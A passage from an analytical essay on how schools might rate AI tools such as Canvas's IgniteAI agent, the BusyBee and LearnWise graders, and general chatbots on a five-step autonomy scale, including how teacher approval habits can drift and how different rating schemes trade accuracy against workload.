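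Its weakness is that nobody knows how to weigh the gains against the losses. A gain in planning time and a loss of critical judgement have no common unit, so two teachers could honestly reach opposite results for the same chatbot. Balzan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the idea empirically. They suggest surveys, classroom experiments that compare the three uses, and records of how students revise their work.

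### Agents in learning platforms

Some products do too many things for a single step on the scale to describe them. Schools and universities use Canvas to set assignments and record grades. In early 2026 its maker, Instructure, added an AI agent that carries out requests made in ordinary language. Instructors can ask it to change course settings, extend deadlines across several modules or write a discussion prompt, according to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent now available for instructors in the U.S. and Latin America*.

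A separate guide, Instructure's *What IgniteAI Agent can't do*, lists the agent's limits. The agent can take only actions that its user is authorised to take, and the user has to approve all content and changes before students see them. It will not modify grades in the gradebook. However, Instructure's *How do I provide feedback to IgniteAI Agent?* includes grades among the things the agent helps to manage, so a school would be wise to ask what managing grades involves.

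If an instructor tells an agent to move a deadline to Friday, she has made the decision and the agent completes a task, which is step 1. If she asks it which students should get an extra week, its answer is a proposal about particular students, which is step 3, even though she would type both requests into the same box.

Marking in Canvas is a separate feature. When the instructor clicks a button, suggested scores and comments appear for each criterion. Instructure's *How do I use the IgniteAI Grading Assistance for SpeedGrader?* requires her to review them before she submits the assessment, so this feature is also step 3. The guide warns that the feature does not check facts and has limited defences against attempts to manipulate the grading, so she has good reason to read the essay.

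Other marking tools start without a request. Once a school enables Agilix's assistant BusyBee, it drafts scores and comments as students hand in work and saves them for the teacher, according to the company's *Grading Assistant*. BusyBee needs less prompting than the Canvas agent, but a teacher still has to approve each draft.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes autonomy, which is how far an agent works without its user, from agency, which depends partly on the tools it can use. The Canvas agent can act through more than 500 of the platform's programming interfaces, according to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent for Canvas*, but it starts only when prompted. BusyBee's marking function has a much narrower job but starts by itself. A school can limit an agent's agency, for instance by blocking access to the gradebook, or its autonomy, for instance by requiring approval for every change.

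A single setting can remove the instructor's approval. LearnWise promises instructors in *Faster feedback turnaround at high-volume moments* that "nothing reaches students without your confirmation". Its *Automated assessment for online courses and certificate programs* describes another mode of the same grader. Once a user turns it on and uploads a list of assignments, students get grades and feedback on those assignments without any action by an instructor. One essay in a course can therefore be at step 3 and another at step 4 or 5.

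Providers can also rule out such a change. OpenEduCat's *AI Grading* describes a feature that drafts feedback but never suggests a grade, whatever model a school connects to it.

People can easily overestimate how common these tools are. *Higher Ed's AI Integration Overhyped, New Data Shows* (Palmer, 2026) reports on the first analysis by Canvas's owner of the external tools that colleges and universities connect to the platform. No AI tool was among the 100 most popular. However, the analysis did not cover features built into Canvas, which instructors can start using without installing anything.

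### Shifts that no setting records

Teachers approved 48% of BusyBee's suggested feedback when it launched in spring 2025, 57% that autumn and 63% by spring 2026, according to Agilix's *What Three Million Graded Submissions Taught Us About Trust* (2026). Teachers had to approve every draft throughout this period, so BusyBee remained at step 3.

Agilix's *BusyBee Hits 2M Graded Submissions* reports that the share of feedback that teachers accepted without changes rose from 41% to 59% in seven months. Agilix attributes the rise to better prompts and newer models. That may well be right, but teachers who checked less carefully would produce the same trend. The company's figures are also hard to compare.

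BusyBee now grades about a million submissions a month. In Agilix's *Six Million Graded Submissions, 150,000 Teacher Hours Returned* (2026), chief executive Curt Allen says that very large school systems are asking whether teachers can still review every draft. If they can't, a system may still have an approval button, but teachers may click it without reading the draft. A representative of CoGrader, another marking tool, told Edutopia that he regularly urges teachers to read the comments instead of quickly clicking "approve".

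A general chatbot has no approval button. OpenAI's *Education terms* allow teachers to use their accounts for both lesson planning and learning assessment. In the same conversation, a teacher can draft a worksheet (step 1), ask for a summary of a student's mistakes (step 2) and request a mark (step 3). Nobody else will know if she then copies marks into the gradebook without reading the essays.

A 2025 analysis by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gives some evidence of how often teachers hand marking over. It covered about 74,000 conversations with educators, of which 7% concerned assessing students, and classified conversations by whether users delegated a task or worked on it with Claude. Campus Technology's *Top 3 Faculty Uses of Gen AI* (2025) gives a delegation rate of 48.9% for keeping student records and evaluating performance. Axios' *Educators are turning to AI, even for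 grading* (2025) reports the same figure as the share of grading conversations that turned the task over fully, which is a stronger claim about a narrower activity.

Neither version shows what the educators did next. Someone who delegates marking an essay may later read the essay and change the mark, or may never use the mark. The analysis covered only 11 days near the end of an academic year, and Anthropic did not publish the full data (WYSU, 2025). In an accompanying survey, 22 university teachers thought the chatbot was least effective at grading.

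Defenders of the five-step scale can answer part of this objection. The scale rates decisions, so one product can be at several steps, and the scale should register a change of setting. But somebody has to rate the decision again after the change. When only a teacher's habits change, the official step stays the same, and the school would need a test with planted errors to notice the change.

### What each remedy loses

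A school could rate each decision separately, giving Canvas one step for deadlines, another for feedback and another for marks. This is the most accurate way to use the scale, but forty products with five decisions each need 200 ratings, and some will soon be out of date. Separate ratings can also hide connections between decisions. A practice platform may choose exercises at step 4, while an adviser approves course placements at step 3. The ratings don't show that the placements depend on the platform's mastery estimates. The European Commission avoids this problem by assessing linked systems as one.

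Another remedy is a profile that rates each system separately on several dimensions, such as authority, stakes, reversibility and what students still do for themselves. It would show the difference between asking a chatbot for a fact and asking it for a finished program, but it would no longer put all the systems in a single order. With authority and stakes alone, a school could not rank the seven pairs on which the two orders disagreed, because in each pair one system has more authority and the other has higher stakes. Further dimensions can only add to the number of such pairs. Adding up the ratings would restore an order, but a rather arbitrary one. For example, the maths platform (4 + 1) and the teacher dashboard (2 + 3) would both score 5.

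A school could also keep one scale and apply strict rules only above a certain level of stakes. OpenAI's *Usage policies* take roughly this approach, prohibiting the automation of high-stakes decisions in education and other sensitive areas without human review. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* sets a broader limit, prohibiting users from using the company's agent for any automated decisions in education without human involvement. Read literally, that would include choosing a practice exercise.

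Suppose a school requires evidence and a named reviewer for every decision at step 3 or above that can affect a student for a term or longer. Among the eight test systems, the rule covers the course recommender, the essay marker, the placement tool and the school assignment system. It misses the dropout score, which only provides information, even though Wisconsin's scores meant different things for White and non-White students. Starting the rule at step 2 would cover the dropout score but not the dashboard.

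This lower threshold is probably the best compromise for most schools, provided they rate decisions instead of products. They could then write a full profile only for decisions above the threshold, which in this example means five profiles instead of eight. The maths platform would still fall below the threshold unless the school treated a year of exercises as one decision.
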